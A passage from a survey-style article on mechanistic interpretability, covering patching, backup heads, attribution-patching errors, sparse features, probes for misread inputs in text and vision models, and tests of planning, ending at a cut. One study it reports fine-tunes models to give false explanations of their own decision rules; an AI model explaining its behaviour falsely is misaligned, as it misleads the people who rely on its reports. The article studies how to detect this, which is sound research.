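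The interaction shrinks as the two inputs become more alike. When they differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the two directions ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15.

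The most similar pair is not always the best one. Swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated, so heads that detect repetition do much the same in both runs and barely show up in the results. One such head ranked second with the less similar pair but dropped out of the top 26 with the swapped names. An investigator therefore has to guess what kind of information went wrong before choosing a pair that can reveal it.

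### Heads that back each other up

The first section described two heads that each look harmless when only that head is removed. In the invented example below, head A or head B alone is enough to make the model write "is".

| Heads removed | Gap between "is" and "are" |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| A | 3.0 |
| B | 3.0 |
| A and B | -1.0 |

Only removing both heads lowers the gap, by 4.0. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the single effects, the joint effect is

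$$e_{AB} = e_A + e_B + I_{AB},$$

and here the interaction $I_{AB}$ accounts for all of it. Testing every pair is feasible in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and so 10,296 pairs. There are already 487,344 groups of three.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the name task by removing the three heads that normally copy the right name to the output. The model's preference for that name, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing the backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in its activity, gradient and the effect of removing it, as long as the rest of the model is intact.

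Their solution is to remove the known heads $S$ first and then test every other head $u$ again:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}.$$

In the table, B scores 4.0 once A is removed. On the name task, the score separated the eight backups from other heads with an accuracy of 0.941. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. However, the researcher has to know $S$ in advance, and if A and B both look irrelevant, the researcher has no indication of which to remove first.

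Researchers disagree about what backups are doing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the model Pythia-1B partly compensates for the loss of many heads in its later layers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that components which seem to step in were already active and opposing the missing one. They tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the correct verdict. The team varied this signal in steps, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to its full opposite ($\lambda = -1$), and measured what each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict:

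$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

As the signal weakened, the contributions of later units changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only when needed would have stayed flat until the signal was weak enough. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of them the slope was negative, meaning the unit normally opposes the signal and does so less as the signal weakens. The team had picked units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

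On either account, removing one component understates its effect. If A pushes the gap up by 3 and B responds by pushing it down by 1, removing A lowers the gap by only 2. Whether a component helps can even depend on which other components are present. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed the 26 heads of the known name circuit, the score fell by 4.75, but when they removed all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is working but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone.

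### A fast estimate of patching, and its errors

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output. If a component's activity changes by $\delta$ between the two runs, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta,$$

where $\nabla_a M$ is the gradient, the rate at which the score $M$ changes with the component's activity $a$. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, cover the whole model.

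The estimate treats the rest of the network as a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the error as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how $M$ curves. Earlier corrections had looked for the curvature in the patched component itself. Zhang and Wang found that most of it comes from the layers after that component, where it was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the local value.

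They compute the curvature term with one extra backward pass and add it to the slope estimate. If the slope gives an effect of 1.0 and the curvature term is -0.4, the corrected estimate is 0.6. The size of the curvature term divided by the size of the slope estimate, here 0.4, serves as a warning score, and they consider an estimate suspect if its score is above about 0.3. For large changes, they split $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

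| Model and task | Uncorrected | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction worked very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the change between runs was so large that a single correction overshot and increased the error. On factual recall, even five steps left errors of about half the range, so the fast estimate is a poor way to trace factual errors in these models.

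Errors in the estimate can hide important components. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. The head had a warning score of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to twelfth. But the warning score raises many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, and only 36% of the estimates it flagged were badly wrong.

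Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that a few components account for most of the error, and that a component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. They therefore patch those few components exactly and add a correction $c_i$, learned from the errors, to the estimate for every other component $i$. Even a perfect estimate would describe only one component at a time, so it would miss heads A and B.

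### Sparse features, circuits and steering

Because heads, MLP blocks and single neurons do not match concepts one to one, researchers look for more meaningful units with a sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that expands a model's activity $h$ into a much longer list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from the list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

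ReLU sets negative values to zero. The training loss penalises reconstruction error and active features. Researchers then name each feature after the texts that activate it. But the features depend on the training text. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

A transcoder uses the same idea to imitate an MLP block, predicting the block's output from its input. Circuit Tracer, a tool based on transcoders, replaces all of a model's MLP blocks in this way and draws a graph of how features influence each other on one prompt. The strength of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

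$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s \, v_{\text{in},t}^{\top} \, J_\ell \, v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}.$$

In this sum, $z_s$ is how active $s$ is, $v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$ is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ describes how attention and the residual stream carry that to $t$, and $v_{\text{in},t}$ is the pattern $t$ responds to. Such a graph might link a feature for "5 minus 4" to one for singular verbs, which is much easier to understand than a list of heads. But the graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently where the transcoders imitate its MLP blocks badly. Any link that matters for a diagnosis therefore needs a patching test in the original.

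Steering changes activity along a chosen direction during a run:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The direction $v$ may be a feature or the average difference between successful and failed runs, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If adding $v$ turns "are" into "is", $v$ is sufficient to control the verb, although the model may normally choose the verb another way. Lee and colleagues also note that the same steering can work on one input and fail on a similar one, that it often changes other behaviours too, and that several features may seem to control the same behaviour.

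### Failures without a single location

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tried to locate where failures arise inside models when a change in wording leaves the correct answer unchanged. They took 677 school mathematics problems and either replaced the characters' names or changed the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". For each of three models, they studied the first 60 problems that the model solved in the original wording but failed in the new one. One layer at a time, they copied activity from the successful run into the failed one at the positions where the two differed.

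| | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved only in the original wording | 33.5% | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| Repaired by patching some layer | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | 0 of 60 |
| Repaired by deleting some layer's MLP block | 46 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Repaired by steering | 12.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues call the failures in Llama-3 localised, those in Mistral distributed and those in Qwen entangled. The last two labels differ in whether deleting attention or deleting MLP blocks repairs more failures. In Mistral, deleting attention repaired 27 problems and deleting MLP blocks repaired 21. In Qwen, the counts were 24 and 29. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

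The deletions make it hard to say what "the responsible component" would mean in Mistral and Qwen. Deleting a single MLP block prevented 29 of Qwen's 60 failures, so by the first section's definition each of those 29 has a cause. On average they have more than four, since deletion worked at a mean of 2.15 layers per problem across all 60 problems. If removing any one of four blocks gives the right answer, there is little reason to call one of them the source.

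Some of these repairs may also be accidental. Deleting a layer affects every later layer, and with around 30 layers to try, one deletion may happen to correct an answer that the model nearly got right. Han and colleagues do not report how often the same deletions make correct answers wrong, which would help to distinguish repairs from chance.

The failure of patching also does not prove that the cause is spread out. If a name swap leaves the number of tokens unchanged, restoring every changed position at the input recreates the original problem, which the model solved. A repair rate of zero suggests that the patches missed part of the difference. "5 dollars" may have more tokens than "$5", which shifts the position of every token after it. The researchers also concentrated on the token that gives the answer. They acknowledge that the damage may occur earlier in the written reasoning, in which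 case the text may already contain the mistake by the time the model reaches the answer.

So in Mistral and Qwen, the failure might come from a group of components that must be patched together to repair it, from an earlier step that these patches did not reach, or from most of the network. Patching one layer at a time cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Locating a failure did not make it easy to fix. Patching repaired 72% of the Llama-3 failures because it used activity from a successful run on the same problem. Steering had to use an average over many problems and repaired only 12%. That rate is clearly higher than steering's 5% on Mistral, but the difference from its 7% on Qwen could be due to chance.

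### Ordinary benchmark failures

Outside such experiments, a failed task seldom comes with a matched prompt on which the model succeeds. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried a method that does not need one. It starts from the gap between the wrong token that the model wrote and a better alternative, much like the gap between "are" and "is":

$$\Delta\ell = h \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{better}}).$$

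The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, then divides this number among the inputs of the last layer, divides each share among the inputs of the layer before, and continues back to the prompt. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, its inputs receive shares $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ with

$$R_j = \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

The version used here preserves this sum only approximately. It gives every word of the prompt a score, which is positive if the word supported the wrong token and negative if it supported the better one.

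The team applied this method to small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, long agent tasks, mathematics and programming. For each failure, four language models proposed the earliest token at which the answer went wrong, and human annotators checked cases where at least two agreed. A failure qualified only if replacing that token put the model back on a correct path and the model had scored the wrong token clearly higher than the replacement. Depending on the benchmark, 17.0% to 40.7% of failures qualified, or roughly 200 of 926 in total. The method could not address the rest under these rules because they had no clean pair of tokens to compare.

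Among the usable cases, the scores for the prompt's words suggested an explanation for most failures outside mathematics. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. For example, the smallest model wrote a comma after a user had forbidden them. The word "commas" in the prompt had hardly counted against writing one, whereas in a larger model it clearly did. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model had correctly begun $(1.0175)^{20}$ as 1.4 and then ranked "0" above "1" as the next digit. No part of the prompt had obviously received too little weight, and the calculation may have gone wrong in individual neurons, which this analysis did not examine.

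People assigned these categories by studying the scores, and to use the category "too little weight", they had to assume they knew which words should matter. The researchers made one causal check, in which hiding the highest-scoring words, about two on average, was enough to turn the model away from the wrong token. This supports the claim that those words drove the error, but it is weaker evidence about words the model supposedly neglected.

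### How to test an attribution

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One simple way to expose it to failure is to compare the chosen components with others. Barez and colleagues define scores for a set of components $S$ and a behaviour measured by $M$:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S)}{M(\text{intact})}.$$

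They recommend computing the same scores for random sets of equal size. If removing five chosen heads cuts a score from 3.0 to 0.6, their necessity is 0.8. That is impressive if removing five random heads gives a necessity of 0.1, but not if it gives 0.7. They also recommend measuring the effect on other behaviours, because a component that every task needs would look necessary for this one.

Random sets of components can be a weak comparison, because most components do little. To test their backup heads more strictly, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real group in damage caused, shift in output and depth. Removing these matched groups revealed the backup heads with an accuracy of only 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The result for the real group therefore depended on which heads were removed, not only on how much their removal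 disturbed the model.

Another way to test a proposed cause is to try a repair. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for patterns in a model's failures, proposes a mechanism, and sets the prediction and the statistical test before running the test. It then searches for a repair, starting with changes to the prompt, and accepts one only if it beats the unchanged model on held-out cases. The repairs improved performance in all 12 combinations of model family and input type, by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points.

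These safeguards work well against wrongly concluding that a repair works. They are weaker checks on the diagnosis, because the held-out set for testing the proposed mechanism is optional, and the program may test an idea on the cases that suggested it. A repair can also work when the diagnosis is wrong, since a new prompt, like the supplied plans in the previous section, may help a model that never had the fault it was written to fix. A more demanding test would be to check whether the repair works better than one designed for a rival diagnosis.

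In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues applied the hardest standard, prediction on new cases, to several of the methods above. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Google's small Gemma-2 2B model, each to follow a known decision rule. For example, a rule might use one to four of the ten facts in a car's description to decide whether to recommend it. They also trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. A language model then had to write down the rule based on ten of a fine-tuned model's decisions and the output of one tool. Another language model applied that written rule to 90 new cases.

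| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model directly worked best when the model's answers were truthful. When they weren't, relevance patching added three to five percentage points, while the logit lens, sparse features and circuit tracing added almost nothing. Relevance patching is related to attribution patching but uses relevance propagation instead of the plain gradient. Its gains look smaller beside the results of a simple program with no access to the model's internals, which listed decision rules that fitted the ten examples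 and had them vote. The program scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, though it had the advantage of starting with the kind of rule to look for.

The test may underestimate how well the internal methods work. It did not include exact patching, and an agent could identify the right facts but still guess the wrong cut-off, such as the price above which the model rejects a car. When no explanation was available, relevance patching improved the score for naming the right facts by 16.8 points, much more than it improved the predictions.

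Zhong and colleagues also checked the tools' scores directly, without a language model to interpret them, on 80 of the models that judged cars. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained over half of the variation in relevance patching's scores. It explained 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, while which fact was being scored explained 47%. A strong logit-lens signal for "colour" in a middle layer may therefore mean only that the description mentions a colour.

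## Did the model misread the input?

One possible explanation for "Now there are 1 dog" was that the model took "4 left" to mean that four dogs remained. To test this, a researcher has to find out how the model interpreted the phrase and whether its answer depended on that interpretation.

### From fragments to words

Detokenization is researchers' name for the early stage in which a language model joins the pieces of a split word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the model had received as "Libert" and "arian". According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a representation of the whole word appears at the word's last token.

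*Inside the LLM Word Factory* takes words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and splits them into pieces. If the model joins the pieces properly, the vector at the last piece should be close to the vector for the intact word. Only some splits work. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted much the same continuations as after "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word.

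To find where the pieces are joined, the researchers paired splits that share a piece. For example, "po" + "or" works and "err" + "or" fails, although both end in the same token. They copied the attention output at "or" in layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts at zero) from the successful run into the failed one. Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a proper representation of the successful word. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP block's output closed 53%. So attention carries information from the earlier piece, and the MLP block combines it with the last one. Words with more pieces take more layers. Copying the whole vector at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece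 words.

A probe at layer 2 predicted whether the model would successfully join a word's pieces, with a score of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences, where guessing gives 0.5. It could therefore flag a misread word before the model answers. However, the method compares each split word with an intact version, so the study could not include names and technical terms that are always split.

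Removing layers gives cruder evidence. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer hardly affected how well the model predicted text. An average over ordinary text could hide damage to the minority of words that are split into several tokens, which may be why layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) did not stand out. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* also found that deleting or swapping layers in the earliest stage was catastrophic. But later layers were never trained on the input they receive after such changes, so this damage need not come from misread words.

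In the next stage, which the same paper calls feature engineering, the layers add information that depends on context. Probes become more accurate, but the model's prediction of the next token hardly improves. This is probably where "left" would take on one of its two meanings.

### Letters: missing or unused?

A model that receives a word as one or two tokens does not receive its letters separately. When it miscounts the letters, an obvious suspicion is that information about the spelling never reached it.

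*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and the models scored close to that. The basic versions of Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1" regardless of the word, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the three numbers.

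Yet probes at the word's last token recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words the probes had not been trained on. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was above 90% for single tokens in the early layers but below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the count but fail to use it.

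But a probe can predict a count without any information about individual letters. A word that contains the same letter three times is usually long, so length alone is a useful clue. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on 16 open models with simple predictors based on facts such as a word's length and which letters it contains. On an ordinary counting task, the probe beat these predictors in only two models. It beat them in 14 after the researchers chose words so that length, repeated letters and the letter being counted no longer predicted the count. Datta and colleagues sampled equal numbers of words for each count, which can link count to length in the same way, so some of their 80% may reflect length.

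With the shortcuts removed, the probes were still 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers at every model size. This gap may still overstate how much information the models left unused, because each probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while each prompt gave the model only three.

Spelling gives a clearer result. For a word's last letter, about 70% of the information the probes found was already in the tokens' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them. In the smallest models, the probe beat the model's own answers by 42 points, but in the largest the difference was about one point. So the last letter was available to the small models too, but they often failed to report it.

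For word length, by contrast, the probe did no better than the simple predictors at the word itself, but a clear signal appeared at the end of the prompt when the prompt asked for the length. The model seems to work out the length when asked. Counting letters probably also takes processing beyond reading them, so a wrong count is weak evidence that the model lacked information about the letters.

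### Images: lost or ignored?

A vision-language model's image encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors, and a connector converts these into a form the language model can process alongside text. A visual detail can be lost in the encoder or the connector, or it can reach the language model without affecting the answer.

Probes at several points in a model can help locate where a misreading began. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether three models represented the positions of points in a chart. Probes recovered the positions with 100% accuracy from all three vision encoders. In LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy then fell sharply in the language layers and did not recover, which suggests a problem in passing information from the encoder to those layers. In InternVL3, accuracy stayed fairly high.

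Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, used pictures without recognisable objects, so that a model could not guess from what usually appears in photographs. Each showed a set of blue points and a copy in red that the researchers had moved, resized or rotated. A typical question was which way the red points should move to line up with the blue ones. Probes on five encoders identified the direction with 83–85% accuracy, and in four open models, probes at the last language layer told left from right with 80–86% accuracy. Yet the models answered only 35–55% of direction questions correctly. Three leading closed models of early 2026 scored 77–83% on the whole benchmark, so the questions were answerable.

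When the researchers gave the coordinates as text instead of a picture, accuracy rose by 40 points, so the language part could do the reasoning when it received the positions in a convenient form. They then trained small parts of the open models on 1,000 examples. Training only the early and middle layers achieved 96–102% of the possible gain, while training only the late layers achieved between -3% and 17%. The encoder's probe scores changed by less than one point.

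Gazak and colleagues conclude that the models had already perceived the layout and that training repaired how that information reached the answer. The evidence is good for shifts and changes of size, which the encoder probes identified 97–100% of the time. They identified rotation only 57–78% of the time, and training on rotation alone left the models at chance, so some information about rotation may be missing or hard to extract. Training on x-y grids also gave no benefit on polar ones. A general repair would probably have helped there too, so the middle layers may instead have learned a new, narrow skill.

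A poor probe result in the encoder does not prove that the detail is lost. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that probes on averaged image features may miss information that is present in another form. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), Takishita, Gala and colleagues restricted how image patches exchanged information inside the encoder and found that the language part of the model could largely compensate.

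*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL 8B on diagrams of nodes and arrows. The model identified an arrow's direction 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, although probes recovered the direction at above-chance rates. To test whether the model used what the probes found, the researchers erased the vectors from which a probe could read the answer. For the shape of a node, this lowered accuracy by up to 55.7 points more than erasing random vectors did. For arrows, accuracy was already close to chance, so the comparison revealed little. Inserting the right information is usually more informative than removing it when the goal is to explain a failure.

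### A test for a misreading

The dog sentence shows how to combine the two methods. Suppose a model writes "are" after "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there".

1. Train a probe on sentences in which earlier words make clear whether "left" means "departed" or "remained". Then apply it to the failed run, at "left" and the full stop after it, from the early layers upwards. Compare it with a predictor that uses only the words.
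2. Choose a clearly worded sentence that also contains "left", such as "There were 9 dogs but 3 got up and left."
3. Copy the vector at "left" from that sentence into the failed run, one layer at a time, and measure whether "is" overtakes "are".
4. Repeat the patch with a sentence in which "left" means "remained". This version should not repair the answer.

Because both sentences use "left", the starting vectors for that word are the same, so a repair has to come from what the model has added to the word from its context. If the clear sentence used "fled" instead, copying the starting vector would replace the word, and the answer would change as if the user had typed "fled". The clear sentence also leaves six dogs, which calls for "are", so a patch that produces "is" cannot have copied its verb from the clear sentence.

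| Probe on the failed run | The patch repairs the answer | The patch does not repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | A misreading probably caused the failure. | There may be a second fault, or the wrong meaning may survive elsewhere. |
| Right meaning | The meaning may have been too weak or in an unusable form, or the patch may have brought something else. | The fault probably came after reading. |
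| No clear meaning | The model may not have settled on a meaning, or the probe may have missed it. | The test is inconclusive. |

The choice of layer to patch can change the result. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, selected questions that seven models answered correctly for a clear photograph but not for a blurred, noisy or dark copy. They ran the models on the poor copy and replaced its image vectors with those from the clear one. Replacing them at the first language layer tested restored 92–100% of the correct answers, as expected, because nearly everything after that point is the same as in the clear run. Replacing them at the last layer tested restored 0–2%. In LLaVA-1.5, the patch lost half its effect around layer 10 of 32.

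By the later layers, the visual information had moved to the text positions. Restoring those positions instead repaired 1–3% of answers at the first layer and 99–100% at the last. In the five models that the researchers probed, the answer was still readable from the image vectors at layers where patching them no longer worked. A late patch that has no effect therefore does not rule out the image as the source of the error. The same would apply to "left" once its meaning had moved to the positions of later words.

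A patch can also fail because of its source. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) studied yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. In 68–91% of errors, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first in at least one middle layer, but patching whole vectors corrected at most one of about 50 errors in each of three models. Zhang concludes that the readable answer played no causal part. But the patches came from pictures whose correct answer was the opposite of the correct answer for the picture being tested. With only two possible answers, this was the wrong answer the model had already given, so even a successful patch would have left the error in place.

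### Asking the model what it read

A user who can't see the model's internal activity can ask it to repeat the request, paraphrase it, or answer a question such as "How many dogs went away?" Exact repetition helps check that the text arrived, because the model may be unable to repeat a sentence that context management removed. But a model can copy "4 left" without resolving whether it means that four dogs went away or that four remained.

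Asking the model to paraphrase the input tests more. If it regularly writes that four dogs stayed behind, a misreading becomes much more likely. If it correctly writes that four dogs went away, the result is less clear, for reasons that depend on when the model was asked for the paraphrase.

If the model paraphrases the request before answering and then answers correctly, the paraphrase's clearer wording may have helped, and the failed run did not have that wording. If the user asks for a paraphrase after the answer, the original prompt's vectors stay essentially the same, because later tokens cannot change the vectors of earlier ones. A correct paraphrase then shows that the model can extract the right meaning from the prompt, but the earlier answer may not have used that meaning.

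In the letter experiments, Acharya and colleagues found that asking about a word's last letter produced a signal at the end of the prompt that was absent when the prompt asked nothing. About 70% of this effect appeared only when the prompt asked for the last letter itself, and a different question about the word's letters added little. Similarly, asking a model what "left" means could lead it to work out a meaning it had not worked out when choosing the verb.

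A model's description can also contradict its answer within a single exchange. When Gazak and colleagues had models describe a picture before answering, this happened in 25–30% of cases. After training, the answers improved greatly, but the descriptions remained wrong. A wrong description therefore does not prove that the model lacked the information it needed to answer.

A user can avoid relying on what the model reports by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. The sentences with different numbers of dogs are an example for text. For images, a user can blur the part that matters. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six models this way on 83 examples where blurring had hardly affected one model's output. The models changed their answers in only 2–11% of cases, although probes on their encoders detected the blur with 72–79% accuracy. Detecting a blur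 is easier than reading the detail underneath it, so the probe results don't show that the encoders had captured the detail. But if an answer stays the same when the blur has made the detail unrecognisable, the model was probably not relying on that detail, even if it can describe the original picture well.

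## Did the model form a plan and use it?

A model that reads "4 left" correctly still has to work out that one dog remains before it chooses the verb. If it writes "are", it may have had no plan to write "1" next, or its plan may have been too weak to affect the verb. Researchers need an experimentally testable definition of planning to distinguish these two cases.

### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen's definition in the first section has two conditions, which they call forward and backward planning. Forward planning means that the representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, with at least one other token in between. Backward planning means that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that suit the later one.

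For example, a model that has just read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the next word is "is", which the model would probably write whatever the capital's name was, so there is no backward planning. The dog sentence can test for both, because the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the number.

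Predicting a later word from the model's activity establishes neither condition. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict numbers several steps ahead, although the task requires no planning. The animal stories described earlier have a similar problem. In one of them, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written "small, curious" before it chose a fox.

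Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use different criteria, based on features from a sparse autoencoder. A feature counts as a plan for a later token if that token is among those it promotes most, and if suppressing the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token after that, and removes the planned token from the output. If suppression works only immediately before the token is due, they call the process improvisation. They don't classify cases where the token was already in the prompt or where suppression turns the output into nonsense.

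These criteria are easier to check automatically, but they require only that the words in between change. Hanna and Ameisen also require those words to suit the planned word. Suppressing a feature could change the words in between for some unrelated reason, which would meet these criteria but not Hanna and Ameisen's.

### The missing verb

Hanna and Ameisen's 360 dog-style sentences combine ten animals with every pair of different numbers from 1 to 9. In 80 of them, the answer is 1 and the correct verb is "is", so a model that always writes "are" is right 78% of the time.

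The two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, failed on the sentences that needed "is", and the 4-billion model did slightly worse than chance on them. The 8- and 14-billion models got them all right. Hanna and Ameisen make the general claim that only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeed consistently. That claim holds for the "a/an" task described below but not for this task, because the 8-billion model also succeeded.

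To check whether the small models could do the subtraction, the researchers supplied the verb and let each model continue. After the correct verb, every model gave the right number every time. After the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the right number almost every time, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did much worse. After a wrong "is", they tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was, apparently because that number agrees with the verb.

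So the small models could work out the number but chose the wrong verb, which makes a misreading unlikely. The full prompt also seems to have avoided the ambiguous word "left", since Hanna and Ameisen's example is "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away."

Two of the three explanations from the first section remain. Either the model had not worked out "1" when it chose the verb, or it had but the number didn't affect the choice. Hanna and Ameisen looked for features at the word "there" that represented the coming number, and found some even in models that did badly. When they multiplied these features by five in sentences where a model had failed, the probability of "is" generally rose. Multiplying a feature at zero has no effect, so wherever the probability rose, the model must already have represented the number, but too weakly. In other failures, the model may not have represented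 the number at all.

Size is not the whole explanation either. The base versions of these models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, never became good at choosing "is", even at 14 billion parameters. They too gave the right number after the wrong verb.

### An accountant

The "a/an" task has the same structure. The model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", and the expected answer is "an accountant". Of the 458 descriptions, 105 require "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the models in between did so less often.

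The researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and was clearly tied to the expected noun. They ran two main interventions and a control:

- Where a model had succeeded, they set its planning features to zero. This made the correct article less likely, but only when that article was "an".
- Where a model had failed, they multiplied the features by five. This greatly raised the probability of "an", including in the 4- and 8-billion models, and again hardly affected "a".
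- As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Setting these to zero occasionally did harm, and multiplying them did not help.

A model can get "a" right by default, so a correct "a" is no evidence of a plan.

The planned noun seems to influence the choice of article largely through other features, which promote "a" or "an". If the "accountant" feature instead promoted the token "an" directly, the model would not be using the noun to choose the article. To test for this, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the planning features again but kept all other features at their original values. The benefit disappeared, and the change did harm as often as it helped.

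The mid-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded, and strengthening the features that were active improved the result. Their failures therefore seem to come from a weak representation of the noun, since the connection from noun to article appears to work.

However, some of these "failures" may not be errors. Someone who handles financial records could also be a bookkeeper, and a model that planned that word would correctly write "a". Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that models do not always plan for the intended noun. The dog sentences don't have this problem, because only one number is correct.

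### Rhymes

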